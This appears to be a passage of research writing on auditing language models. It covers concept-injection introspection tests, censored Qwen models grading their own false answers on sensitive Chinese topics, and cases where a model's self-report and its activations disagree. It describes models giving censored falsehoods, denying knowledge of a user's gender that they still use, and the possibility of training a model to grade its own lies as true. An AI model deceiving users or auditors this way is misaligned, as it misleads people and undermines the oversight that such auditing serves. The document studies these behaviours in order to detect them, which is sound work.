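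The test addresses the simplest alternative explanations, but not the one from Singh and colleagues. Adding the vector for "bread" to a sentence about trains may make later layers process that sentence much as if it contained a stray mention of bread. The model could then pick the odd sentence out of five, as it would if the text itself were odd, without representing anything about itself.

Another experiment by Lindsey partly answers this. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All nine models did substantially better than chance, so the injection doesn't simply make them misread the text. But a model could name the injected word because of its tendency to mention that word, and it could repeat the sentence by ordinary copying.

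Researchers could learn more by putting an out-of-place word in one sentence, injecting a vector into the model's activations on another, and asking the model which sentence had the injection. A model that only detects oddness should choose the wrong sentence about as often as the right one.

### Having a censored model grade its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues asked censored Chinese models whether their own answers were true, and the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. This is the strongest case for asking the model, and it doesn't depend on introspection.

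The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, limiting how many came from each topic, and used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They compared the answers with their list of more than 1,500 true facts. The main models tested were Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and each produced ten answers per question.

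In the lie-detection part of the study, the censored model then classified its own answers as true or false. It did almost as well as the uncensored model, whose performance served as an upper bound. This is surprising, because the censored model had just written the falsehoods itself. Linear probes trained on true and false statements about unrelated matters reached similar accuracy. Because of that training data, the probes can't have learned to recognise the usual phrases of Chinese censorship. They also need less compute, because a probe only calculates a weighted sum of activations, while asking the model means running it again.

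A model that gives a false answer can still grade that answer as false. One likely reason is that censorship training mostly covers answers to users' questions about Falun Gong and seldom covers grading finished answers. If so, the method depends on a gap in the training. Taboo models lack this gap and reject even a correct guess. A developer could presumably train a model to grade its own false answers as true.

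The choice of questions also helped, because the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. The truthful answers showed that the models had much of the relevant knowledge.

The censored model's grading is not introspection by Song and colleagues' definition, because an uncensored model can grade the answers at least as well from outside. The censored model compares a text with the information it has about history. This distinction doesn't matter to an auditor as long as the method finds the falsehoods, but it does when only the suspect model has the information, because there is then no uncensored model to check its grades against.

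Grading can mark an answer as false, but it doesn't supply the missing fact. To recover such facts, Casademunt and colleagues tested ways of getting more honest answers by changing the prompt or the model's weights or activations. Giving the model examples of truthful answers and training it on unrelated honesty data were among the most reliable. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but none of them stopped the false answers completely.

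They also measured what an auditor could learn by asking the same question ten times. A fact counted as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it, and as a lie if they contradicted it more often. An auditor who doesn't have the list of facts can't score answers this way, and might take a falsehood for the truth if the model repeated it consistently.

### When the report and the activations disagree

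When a model's answer denies something that a reader finds in its activations, either the answer or the reader could be wrong. The activations are what the model actually computed, but the reader's description of them can be inaccurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training of Anthropic's verbalizers does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. Activation oracles sometimes produce made-up answers. In the blackmail evaluation, the model's written output included a suspicion that anyone who trusted the descriptions over the text would have missed.

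An activation reading can be correct without contradicting the model's own report. If a user asks a model whether it is thinking about aquariums, the question itself puts "aquariums" into the activations. A moon model that says it isn't thinking about the moon while it does arithmetic may be describing fairly what it is doing, even if fine-tuning has left a constant shift towards "moon" in its activations.

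A model's report can match its activations and still be false. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional, which matched the activations even though the model hadn't written the word.

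This experiment is some of the best evidence that a model's self-report can depend on its earlier activations. It also shows how altering those activations can produce a false report. An auditor therefore can't treat the model's answer as an independent check on a reading of the activations, because the same activations may have produced both.

Testing whether the model uses the information is a better check. The gender models' answers to the 400 two-option questions showed that they used the user's gender, which they denied knowing. If their advice had been the same for men and women, the readings would have shown only that the activations contained the user's gender, and it would be much less clear that the denial was false.
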